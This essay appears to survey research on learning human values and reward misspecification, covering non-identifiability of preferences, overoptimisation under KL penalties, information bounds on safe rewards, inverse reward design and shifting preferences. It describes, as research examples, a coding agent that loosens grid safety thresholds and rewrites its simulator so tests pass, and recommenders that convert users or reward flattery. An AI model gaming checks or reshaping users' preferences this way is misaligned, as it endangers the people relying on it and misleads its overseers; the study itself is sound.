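where *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are constants that don't depend on the person. The three absurd splits are therefore always within a fixed margin of the simplest one. Sensible splits have absurd twins as well. If one puts a minus sign in front of the reward and another inside the planner, the result is a person who behaves identically and wants the exact opposite, at almost no extra length.

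A fixed margin can still matter. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a theory's weight, so a theory ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. But the margin depends on the programming language, and it would be odd if that choice decided whether the courier liked or hated the lane. Which languages count as reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible split is much more complex than the absurd ones, so that a preference for simplicity would favour the absurd ones. They argue for this but do not prove it. A sensible split has to specify every bias in detail. For instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers have influenced how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a sensible split has to include the size of each effect. Opinions about what is rational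 also vary between cultures and individuals, and even one person's opinions change when an experimenter argues with her, so any particular split contains information about whoever made it. Thinkers have also looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without success.

This part of the case is weaker. The arguments make it plausible that a sensible split of a person's policy into aims and biases is complicated, but the policy itself is also extremely complicated, since a brain produces it. The shortest program for the policy might work by way of her aims and biases, in which case the sensible split would be among the simplest. The same argument could also be made about physics, by positing empty initial conditions and a single law that produces exactly the events that occurred, yet physicists still rely on simplicity. The minus-sign argument doesn't depend on the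 conjecture, however, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone can't distinguish a person's values from their opposite.

Armstrong gives a shorter version of the argument in the essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. Shah, who reposted it, finds the proof suggestive but cautions that it is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He says it doesn't clearly extend to regularisation, the penalties on complicated models that engineers use in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann did check measures that also count a program's running time. The indifferent split remains near the minimum on these measures, and so do the other two if the planner can read the code that computes the reward.

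### Assumptions from outside

People judge one another's aims and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They call these beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational "normative assumptions". Engineers could build such assumptions into a machine. Shah's examples include methods that assume a specific error, such as giving too much weight to immediate pleasures. Other methods learn people's errors from data, but without some assumptions about those errors, they might well infer the opposite of the true values. Training on human comparisons also relies on such an assumption. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) points out that this training treats people's choices as rational and in line with their long-term objectives.

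This reply does not refute the theorem, because the learned values now depend on an assumption that behaviour cannot confirm. Shah expects any specific model of human error to be wrong, because people are so complicated. The hope is that an only slightly wrong model will give good enough results.

Stronger assumptions allow stronger conclusions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different genres of film. If we assume only that such a person's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero, a system that always copies her latest choice has a guarantee almost as good as hers. Copying adds at most the regret of one bad choice. But under this assumption no method can be guaranteed to learn the reward itself, because someone who settles on thrillers may like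 them slightly more than comedies or far more.

If the analyst instead assumes that she becomes Boltzmann-rational with a known β, the analyst can infer how much more she likes thrillers from how often she chooses them. Either way, the analyst has to assume that she eventually discovers what is good for her, an assumption that may not hold for Bob.

### Looking inside and intervening

The process behind a decision might also reveal its aim. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against an opponent who is betting confidently. She has a full house, which beats anything he could hold except four tens, and she calls. She might be calling because she wants his money and infers from the cards that he probably doesn't have the tens, or because she wants to flatter him by letting him win and infers from his confidence that he does. The two rewards are exact opposites, and her call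 is rational under both. Someone who could see her reasoning could tell which reward she was pursuing.

But that person would have to know what the parts of the calculation stand for, and nothing in a brain is labeled. Armstrong's essay gives a simpler case, a machine that presses one button until an outsider operates a switch, and then presses another. The switch could represent coercive brain surgery, release from annoying social obligations or a change in what the machine enjoys. Knowing the machine's full program doesn't settle which. One reader objected that the question of values may not apply to such a device, any more than it does to a retractable pen. Armstrong replied that many human values that people haven't examined much behave like the device, because considerations of doubtful relevance sway them.

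Researchers can also test a person instead of only watching her. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models someone who repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates and learns from the results as she perceives them. In one version, she perceives a real success as a success with probability *u* and a real failure as a success with probability *v*. If an option succeeds with probability μ, she learns as though it succeeded with probability *u*μ + *v*(1 − μ). Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only her choices can't tell her from an unbiased person whose options succeed at those rates.

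For instance, if *u* = 0.2 and *v* = 0.6, a parking spot that is free 80% of the time seems to her free 28% of the time, while one that is free 60% of the time seems free 36% of the time. She will tend to choose the worse spot, and an observer who sees only her choices will think it is the better one. In simulations with up to 800 choices per person, classifiers meant to identify the biased people were right half the time, no better than chance.

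Confirmation bias is easier to detect. A person who has it discounts the failures of an option she already believes in. If an experimenter makes that option fail repeatedly, she keeps choosing it after an unbiased person would have given it up. In the simulations, 16 to 27 rounds were enough to tell the two apart very reliably. But forced failures can't reveal the constant misperception if *v* = 0, and Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real use. Their test also works only because they decided beforehand which biases were possible. Armstrong and Mindermann's analyst knows how the person would respond to every possible test, but still can't separate her values from her errors without such a decision.

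### Words, reflection and smaller tasks

What people say, and what they choose after careful thought, may be better evidence of their values than their habits are. Steinhardt and Evans mention the premise that people's decisions tend to fit their values better when they take more time, consult experts or try out the options. If so, predicting what someone would choose on reflection is enough to learn her values, even though predicting her ordinary behaviour isn't. On Arbital, Christiano similarly considers defining an outcome's value as how valuable a person would judge it to be after extensive deliberation. The courier's employer, for example, could show her both routes on a quiet afternoon and ask which she prefers.

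Shah would add the assumption that inferences from speech and from action should mostly agree, with rules for the cases where they don't. He is optimistic about this, but knew of no work that tried to resolve such conflicts. Speech is also behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann's policy already includes everything a person would say. Trusting a person's considered statements over their habits is therefore another assumption from outside the policy, though a more plausible one than most. It can still fail, because Bob might think hard about smoking and remain in denial.

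A machine can't avoid the choice by staying uncertain, either. Suppose that, after all possible evidence, an assistant assigns equal probability to Bob valuing a cigarette at 3 and at −1. The average is 1, so it offers him the cigarette. Shah points out that such a machine ends up maximising a single function, the average, and all the same problems return. He adds that most researchers want uncertainty for other reasons.

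Christiano grants that the problem is manageable in sufficiently narrow domains, where people act more or less rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. His example is driving from one place to another, which is most of the courier's work. If she misses a turning and doubles back, we can tell she made a mistake without a theory of human values. He thinks the approach probably fails for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies, because those decisions have consequences outside any simple domain. There is therefore some room to outdo people at narrow tasks, but not in the cases that worried Christiano. He thinks methods for simple domains might become building blocks for a full solution, perhaps even a fairly simple one, but expects that this would take new ideas.

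## The view that a rough reward suffices under limited optimisation

Suppose the courier's employer has only a poor estimate of what she values, and uses it to choose among the four routes she already drives. At worst, she ends up on the worst of those four. If the software instead searches every possible path through the city, one error in the estimate can send her somewhere she would never have gone. Some researchers conclude that how closely a learned reward has to match the true one depends on how strongly the learned reward is optimised. If they are right, a rough account of human error might be enough to improve modestly on what people do.

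### What a penalty on drift does

Language-model developers limit the pursuit by charging for drift from the starting model. For a single prompt, let π<sub>0</sub>(*z*) be the probability that the starting model gives output *z*, and *r*(*z*) the learned reward for that output. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,r(z)\;-\;\beta\sum_z \pi(z)\log\frac{\pi(z)}{\pi_0(z)}.$$

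The second sum is the KL divergence, and β is the price put on it. (The β in the Boltzmann formula is a different number.) At the best policy, moving a little probability from one output to another gains nothing, so *r*(*z*) − β log(π(*z*)/π<sub>0</sub>(*z*)) must be the same for every output. Solving for π gives

$$\pi(z)=\frac{\pi_0(z)\,\exp\big(r(z)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{z'}\pi_0(z')\,\exp\big(r(z')/\beta\big)}.$$

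Training therefore reweights the starting policy by exp(*r*(*z*)/β), and a lower β means heavier optimisation.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, applies this formula to a model with three possible outputs, whose true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone. The third output has far more of this feature than the others, so the learned rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, and the worst output scores highest. Gans gives the average quality at the start and in the limit, and the values in between are calculated from the formula.

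| β | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.05 | 89.2% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.613 | 0.857 |
| 0.01 | 76.8% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31.0% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Towards 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Quality peaks at about 0.862, when β is near 0.035. The learned reward keeps rising as β falls, but once β is below about 0.008, the trained model is worse than the untrained one.

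The learned reward correctly ranks output 1 above output 2, by 0.14, but wrongly ranks output 3 above output 1, by 0.02. Under light optimisation (β = 0.05), training multiplies the odds of output 1 against output 2 by about 16, but the odds of output 3 against output 1 by only 1.5. Under heavy optimisation (β = 0.005), it multiplies the odds of output 3 against output 1 by 55. Light optimisation acts mainly on the large differences in reward, which are correct here, while heavy optimisation also acts on the small, mistaken difference between the two highest-scoring outputs.

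Developers would have trouble spotting this error in advance. The learned reward correlates at 0.88 with true quality across the starting model's outputs, because the model produces the output that the reward scores wrongly only once in fifty tries. Gans proves that if the learned reward equalled true quality, optimisation at any β would not lower average quality.

### Nearly accurate rewards

Heavy optimisation can be unsafe even when the reward is almost always accurate. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, imagine designers who can guarantee that an agent's values rarely differ from the true ones. In their railway example, an agent controls two switches. People value the four settings at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, depending on which, and 0 if both turn and crash. The agent's values match on the first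 three settings but put the crash at 1, so an agent that optimises them without limit will crash the trains.

Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state as perfect, a value function that is wrong about a single state can be enough to produce the worst possible result. In a continuous world, no tolerance or error rate above zero rules out this failure, because a designer's tests can always miss a thin spike of false value at the worst point. But the proof shows only that such value functions exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues expect the most natural ones to be well aligned when the guarantee is strong.

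Thin spikes also matter much less when optimisation is limited. Suppose the starting policy causes the crash once in a million times, and the crash scores 1 while every other result scores 0.9. β then has to fall to about 0.007 before the crash becomes as likely as all other results combined.

A reward can also fail without a spike. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that, like its owners, cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it weighs the two wrongly, it may serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

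They recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as Jessica Taylor's quantilizer. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction *q* of actions, in the proportions in which a starting policy would take them. No action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the starting policy. In Gans's example, a quantilizer that uses the top half gives output 3 only 4% of the time and reaches an average quality of 0.88, better than any β achieves. Quality falls to 0.80 with the top tenth and 0.4 with the top fiftieth, so somebody still has to choose a suitable *q*.

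### How much information a safe reward must carry

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, call objectives that score outcomes consequentialist and objectives that score actions deontological. Imitation, with its guarantees of staying close to the demonstrator, is deontological. A consequentialist objective can reward a cure for cancer even if nobody knows how to find one, but it leaves the agent free to use extreme means. The drift penalty mixes the two kinds, because it lowers an output's score if the starting model would rarely produce it, whatever the result.

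Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward counts power cuts and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass, which puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designers could patch this once they knew of it, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

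They define a safety threshold *V*<sup>†</sup> between two levels of true reward. The upper level, *V*<sub>0</sub>, is the best that a policy can achieve if someone chooses it knowing nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. For instance, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The lower level, *V̄*, is what a fully capable agent achieves by maximising a reward unrelated to the designer's wishes. They expect this to be much worse, because such an agent would rearrange the world to serve an arbitrary goal.

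Let *r*\* be the true reward and *r̂* the one the agent maximises. Marklund and colleagues prove that if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold on average, then

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;d_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}\big(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2\big)\Big).$$

The left side is the number of bits of information that *r̂* carries about *r*\*. On the right, *p*<sub>att</sub> is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. The other factor is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities *V*<sup>†</sup> and *V̄* + *σ̄*/2, where *σ̄* is the standard deviation of the true reward that an unrelated goal yields.

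Their toy version shows where the two factors come from. Each outcome is independently either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. Suppose each outcome has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being safe and a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. One can picture all the outcomes being split at random into a million groups, with one group then drawn at random and only its outcomes attainable.

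The designer has to fix the reward before the draw, and the agent then chooses the attainable outcome with the highest score. For that outcome to be safe 90% of the time, the reward must rank a safe outcome first in about 90% of the groups, since any of them might be drawn. An uninformed reward would do this in one group out of a thousand. Raising the rate to 90% takes at least 8.5 bits per group and, because the groups are independent, at least 8.5 million bits in total. Making the reward more accurate for some groups than for others doesn't reduce this total.

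That is only about a megabyte, but a choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so a designer who relied on comparisons would need at least 8.5 million of them. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent, which is a whole history of prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the coin factor counts the bits needed to find some safe outcome, which may be far fewer than the bits needed to describe one in full. The size of the requirement depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are, which nobody has measured.

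### Why a little optimisation still helps

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can convey, some learned reward within that limit beats *V*<sub>0</sub> when optimised by the right amount. The theorem requires only that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others.

The proof uses the reweighting formula. Let λ = 1/β be the optimisation pressure, so that λ = 0 leaves the starting policy unchanged. Differentiating the formula shows how average true reward *V* responds to the first small push:

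$$\frac{dV}{d\lambda}\Big|_{\lambda=0}=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(\hat r,\,r^*).$$

If the learned reward tends to be higher where the true reward is higher, a small amount of optimisation raises the true reward on average. In Gans's example, the covariance between the two is 0.0097, and at β = 1 average quality rises by about that much, from 0.743 to 0.753.

To prove the theorem, Marklund and colleagues choose a learned reward that is a small multiple of the true one plus independent random noise. The noise averages out, so the covariance is positive however little information the reward carries. Real reward models seldom make such random errors. A model that overrates a confident tone does so whenever that tone occurs. In Gans's example, if output 3 made up half of the starting model's outputs and the others a quarter each, the covariance would be negative and even slight optimisation would lower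 quality. A rough reward therefore suffices only if its errors are rare under the starting policy.

The theorem also doesn't give the right amount of optimisation pressure. Developers have to find it by measurement, as Leo Gao and colleagues did for language models.

### How far the assumptions hold

The information bound assumes that knowing one outcome is good gives no information about any other. Real reward models are useful because they generalise, so Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes in known groups, where all members of a group are equally good. The bound keeps the same form, but *p*<sub>att</sub> becomes the chance of reaching any outcome in a group. They argue that this changes little if similar outcomes are attainable under the same conditions, because a whole group is then as hard to reach as any one member.

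This doesn't fit the courier's work well. On almost any morning, some route will deliver every parcel by noon, even though any particular sequence of turns and traffic lights is unlikely to be available. If all outcomes in which every parcel arrives by noon are equally good, the courier can almost always achieve one of them, and the factor of a million falls to about one. In the toy example, the requirement drops from 8.5 million bits to 8.5 bits. This is only a lower bound, so it doesn't show that a safe reward would be easy to specify. But the claim that specifying one must be prohibitively hard depends on how people's values group outcomes. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work.

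They also assume that knowing which outcomes are attainable gives no information about which ones are good. This assumption can fail if people have adapted their wishes to what their surroundings offer.

The designer in the theorem fixes the reward once, before the agent learns about the environment. If she could wait until nature had drawn a group, she would need to find a safe outcome only in that group, and the bound would again be 8.5 bits. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest that agents keep learning what the designer wants, from feedback as they act, from questions about outcomes they are unsure of, and from evidence in the environment. The courier's employer, for instance, could ask her about a new route before sending her down it. The bound doesn't apply to this arrangement, but that doesn't show the arrangement is safe.

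A fixed objective causes problems even if it was right at first. Gans considers a model trained on one weighting of helpfulness, harmlessness and other criteria, which people later use under another weighting. Heavy training concentrates the model on the outputs that are best under the old weighting, so it loses outputs that would be better under the new one. He suggests leaving the model broadly capable and selecting among its outputs afterwards, where that is practical, or else keeping β high.

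The agent in the theorem also knows its environment completely and finds the exact maximum. In practice, developers often stop training early and then deploy a system whose parameters no longer change. Such a system isn't explicitly maximising anything when people use it, though it might still behave as if it were. Marklund and colleagues say it is an open question under what conditions such a system is safe.

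### What counts as a catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy have since revised the scale on which they judge failure. In an early version of their earlier paper, they set the lower level at *V̄*, the result of pursuing an unrelated goal. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), they consider this problematic because *V̄* is catastrophic only if a capable agent with an arbitrary goal would do great damage, and whether it would depends on facts about the environment that aren't obvious.

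The new scale runs between two values that don't depend on what such an agent would do. Baseline value, *V*<sup>∅</sup>, is what people get if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value, *V*<sup>⊥</sup>, is the value of a history of the world that has nothing to do with their preferences. Formally, it is a random history, independent of the true reward, drawn from the distribution that the shortest computer program can describe. For η between 0 and 1, performance *V* is η-catastrophic if

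$$V\;\le\;\eta\,V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)\,V^{\varnothing}.$$

In the grid example, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which about 4.1 comes from the good state people have already created and 3.7 from improvements they would go on to make. The orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that lowers the total to 3.9 has undone half of the benefit. A robot that knocks over a vase also lowers the value below the baseline, but only slightly.

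They use the computer game Minecraft to show why orthogonal value is bad enough to serve as the other end of the scale. A human player might spend years building a city in a world of a billion cells. A program that fills that world with random blocks will almost certainly produce no city, and it is just as unlikely to produce the city the player would hate most, perhaps one consisting entirely of giant spiders. An agent with the wrong goal may destroy what people value without trying to create what they hate, so the worst possible case isn't the right standard for it.

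The inequality in the information bound still holds mathematically, but it bounds the information needed to stay above a threshold defined by *V̄*. Calling every result below that threshold a catastrophe now requires a separate argument about the environment. Goldilocks' Law is less affected. If an agent can stay idle, the best uninformed policy does at least as well as having no agent, so a policy that beats *V*<sub>0</sub> is still beneficial.

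### Uncertainty about the reward as a safeguard

A limit on drift applies equally to the parts of the reward that are reliable and the parts that are guesswork. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose a way to tell the two apart. They treat the reward a designer writes as evidence of what she wants rather than a definition of it. They assume that the better a reward makes the system behave in the environment she had in mind, judged by her true standards, the more likely she is to write it. Every true reward that would have made her choice sensible in that environment remains a candidate.

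In their test, a designer rewards a simulated robot for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. She has seen only dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in her environment, so her reward provides no evidence about it. Suppose crossing the lava is worth +10, 0 or −10 under three equally likely candidate rewards, and the shorter route adds 3 under each. The crossing is then worth 3 on average, so a robot that maximises the average walks into the lava. This is the same failure as offering Bob a cigarette because its average value is positive.

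Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore plan for the worst case. From a set *W* of plausible weights, the robot chooses the path ξ, with features φ(ξ), that solves

$$\max_{\xi}\;\min_{w\in W}\;w\cdot\phi(\xi).$$

The crossing is worth −7 at worst, so the robot goes around it. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the general aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the plausible reward functions.

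The same method handled a reward that the robot could game. Two sensors agreed about the terrain in the designer's environment, but lava later looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. A robot that took the reward literally could head for the lava. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised, because it couldn't tell which sensor the designer meant to rely on. The method also worked when the robot had only raw measurements and no label for lava. All the methods did considerably worse when a classifier labelled the terrain first. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, and the cautious one because it had to infer the plausible rewards from the labels instead of the raw measurements.

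A robot this cautious avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava, so it gives up some of the improvements that made people want a capable agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential, which is close to Marklund and colleagues' suggestion of continued feedback. The robot could tell what to ask about from where the candidates disagree.

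The worst case also depends on the reference point, the option scored as zero under every plausible reward. Suppose one plausible reward values the courier's usual road at 6 and a new road at 10, and another values them at 2 and 1. Measured from the usual road, the new one gains 4 or loses 1, so a cautious planner stays on the usual road. Measured from the new road, the usual one loses 4 or gains 1, so the same planner takes the new road. In the lava tests, the best reference point was the average of the features the robot would have met in the designer's environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues believe this worked because the new environment was similar enough for the robot to find a familiar kind of path. The drift penalty also relies on familiar behaviour, and both methods become less useful as conditions change.

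Finally, the set of candidates has to include something close to the true reward. If the robot represents terrain only by its colour values and its rewards are weighted sums of them, probably none of the candidates describes what the designer wants, and planning for the worst of them offers little protection. The method also uses a simple model of the designer's mistakes that leaves out systematic biases. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes explicit, it assumes that she implicitly knows the true reward, so it can't infer her preference about lava if she hasn't yet formed one.

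## The view that there are no fixed preferences to match

A designer who has never thought about lava may have no preference about it for a robot to infer. Some researchers think people lack settled preferences about many other things too. If so, it may not make sense to ask how closely a learned reward must match the true one. Regret, for instance, has no definite value for someone without a true reward.

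In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue on philosophical grounds that people work out their preferences from reasons and values instead of consulting a stored ranking. A preference only ranks one option above another, but the reasons behind it determine what the person will want next. Suppose the courier takes a side street because she promised a customer not to drive past his house before nine. A courier who likes the side street would make the same choices, but if the customer moves away, only the first courier goes back to the main road. A reward that scores each step separately can't express the promise unless the description of her situation includes the fact that she made it.

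Tan and colleagues propose describing a decision in three stages. The person judges the options by several standards, such as honesty or comfort, then weighs these against one another as far as she can, and finally acts. The weighing depends on the context, so her choices at work may poorly predict how she would weigh the same standards at home.

This doesn't yet show that she has no true reward. Her standards and her way of weighing them might be fixed. If so, they would define a true reward, however complicated. That argument fails if the weighing sometimes gives no answer, or if the answer depends on when she is asked and what has happened to her in the meantime.

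### Values that fit no single scale

Tan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democratic country, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A reward function either scores one option higher or scores them equally. But she may find neither option better and still not find them equally good, which Tan and colleagues call a preferential gap.

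A small raise shows the difference between a gap in her preferences and a tie. If the two countries were exactly equal for her, a slightly higher salary in the secure country would make her prefer it. If there is a gap, she prefers the higher salary to the lower one but still can't choose between the countries. Assigning a single number to each option can't represent these preferences. A learner that treats her hesitation as a tie would therefore advise her to give up her political freedom for a small raise.

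Defenders of a single scale reply that gaps leave people open to exploitation. Suppose she holds an offer from the secure country at the higher salary. She swaps it for a place in the free country, since she prefers neither, and then swaps that for the secure country at the lower salary, which leaves her worse off than when she started. Tan and colleagues answer, following the philosopher Elliott Thornley, that she can protect herself by refusing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. That rule blocks the second swap while still allowing her to have gaps. Tan and colleagues add that experiments have found such gaps in real people.

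Software can also represent gaps in a person's preferences, for example by scoring each option with a range instead of a number. If one option scores between 3 and 8 and another between 5 and 6, neither is clearly better, and the software can leave the choice to the person. It then matches her preferences if its rankings agree with the comparisons she can make and it adds no others.

### Whose preferences, and when?

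Preferences also change, sometimes because of the system meant to satisfy them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this by giving a person a separate reward function for each possible state of mind.

In their main example, a recommendation system can either show a man conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, he values each step without conspiracy theories at 10 and each step with them at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he values each step without them at −100 and each step with them at 100. Both sets of values apply to every step, including steps he spends in the other state.

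If each step is a day and he starts in his natural state, these values give the following totals over five days.

| Whose preferences count | Leave him alone | Show them daily | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| His initial ones, throughout | 50 | −500 | Leave him alone |
| The ones he has each day | 50 | 300 | Show them daily |
| His final ones, looking back | 50 | 500 | Show them daily |

The second rule may seem the most natural, because it counts his satisfaction as he experiences it. A recommender that learns to maximise clicks over time roughly follows this rule. Converting him lowers the total by 100 on the first day and raises it by 100 on every later day, so it produces a net gain whenever there are at least three days. Under the third rule, converting him produces a net gain even if there is only one day. Training a language model on people's verdicts after they have read its answers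 resembles the third rule and can reward flattery.

Following his initial preferences protects him here only because he started in his natural state. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, and if he lost interest, it would convert him back. Initial preferences can also favour changing a person. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that follows his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even after he wants something else.

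Shortening the system's planning horizon isn't a reliable remedy either. A system that maximizes only today's reward has no incentive to convert the man. But clickbait raises reward immediately, while users lose trust in the recommendations later, so only a system with a longer horizon has an incentive to avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules. The most cautious accepts a policy only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would consider it at least as good as having no system. Under this rule, the system leaves the man alone, because his natural self objects to even one day of conspiracy theories. In many settings, however, the rule prevents the system from doing anything.

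The second example uses the same numbers as the first. A woman lies tired on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once energised she wants them, even for times when she will be tired. Many people would want the trainer to nudge her and the recommender to leave the man alone, but any rule based only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike.

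One could object that the numbers omit what distinguishes the cases, such as whether the system changed the person by misleading him. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument partly relies on an incomplete description, but doubt that anyone could elicit everything relevant in practice. The totals for the second rule are also meaningful only if −100 from one state of mind and 100 from another are in the same units, which philosophers and economists dispute.

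They also prove that an ordinary fixed reward can express any of these rules if it can depend on the whole history. In that formal sense, the man has a true reward once somebody has decided which of his preferences count. But even an observer who knows exactly what he wants in each state can't settle which ones count by watching him.

### What people do, say and would endorse

Even at a single moment, "true preferences" could mean at least three things: what a person chooses, what she says she wants, or what she would endorse after thinking it over. Economists call the first two revealed and stated preferences. Online platforms mostly rely on revealed preferences because they have far more data on clicks and viewing time than on people's opinions.

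Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest might want more, or might hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. Their model divides a user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item in front of it, while the reflective self looks ahead and decides whether to visit the platform.

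After each item, the impulsive self carries the user straight on to the next with probability *p*, which they call the content's moreishness. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gains an average of *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability *q*. Every item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. On average, a session therefore consists of 1/(1 − *q*) items that the reflective self wants and *p*/(1 − *p*) further items that it doesn't:

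$$\text{length}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \text{benefit}=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If the benefit would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero.

Take *v* = 3, *W* = 1, *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0. The average session is five items long and its benefit is 10. Now suppose a change in content doubles the average session to ten items. If the new content holds the reflective self's interest for longer (*q* = 0.9), the benefit rises to 20. If the content is only more moreish (*p* = 5/6, with *q* still 0.8), the benefit falls to 5. Session length is the same in both cases, so a platform that only wants to make its users happy can still harm them by maximising session length. With *q* at 0.8, sessions are longest when *p* is 10/11. They then average 15 items and their benefit is zero. If *p* rises any further, the user abruptly quits.

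Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement is nearly optimal for users if no content is very moreish and all content is about equally valuable. They suggest using surveys to check whether a platform meets these conditions, for example by seeing whether people report more satisfaction after longer sessions.

Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, but nothing in the model establishes that they are. This assumption isn't derived from behaviour, and neither is the one needed to conclude that a smoker doesn't value smoking. It is plausible when the impulse is to eat potato chips, but following an impulse can also be better for a person, as when someone too conscientious to take a break wanders off for a walk.

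### Twitter ranked two ways

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured how far behaviour and stated preferences diverge on Twitter (now X). In February 2023, they recruited 806 users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm, which predicts engagement, would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

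The table gives the average difference between the engagement timeline and the chronological one, in standard deviations of the chronological results.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
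| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement timeline, so by that measure users prefer it. When asked, though, they report only a very slight preference for it overall, and they like its political tweets less than the chronological ones. The two measures therefore disagree most clearly about political tweets, and even there the difference is modest.

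Milli and colleagues then simulated a third timeline from the roughly 20 tweets each user had rated, keeping the ten that the user most wanted to see and breaking ties at random. This timeline had less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement timeline, and more happiness.

But almost all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The new timeline's effect on readers' views of either side also did not differ significantly from the engagement timeline's. Ranking by stated preference could therefore give people more of what they already believe. When the researchers instead broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell greatly without this drawback.

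The simulation drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to include. Nobody used the new timeline, so its long-term effects are unknown. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study by Amanda Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preference reduced exposure to people's own racial or religious group. They suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate.

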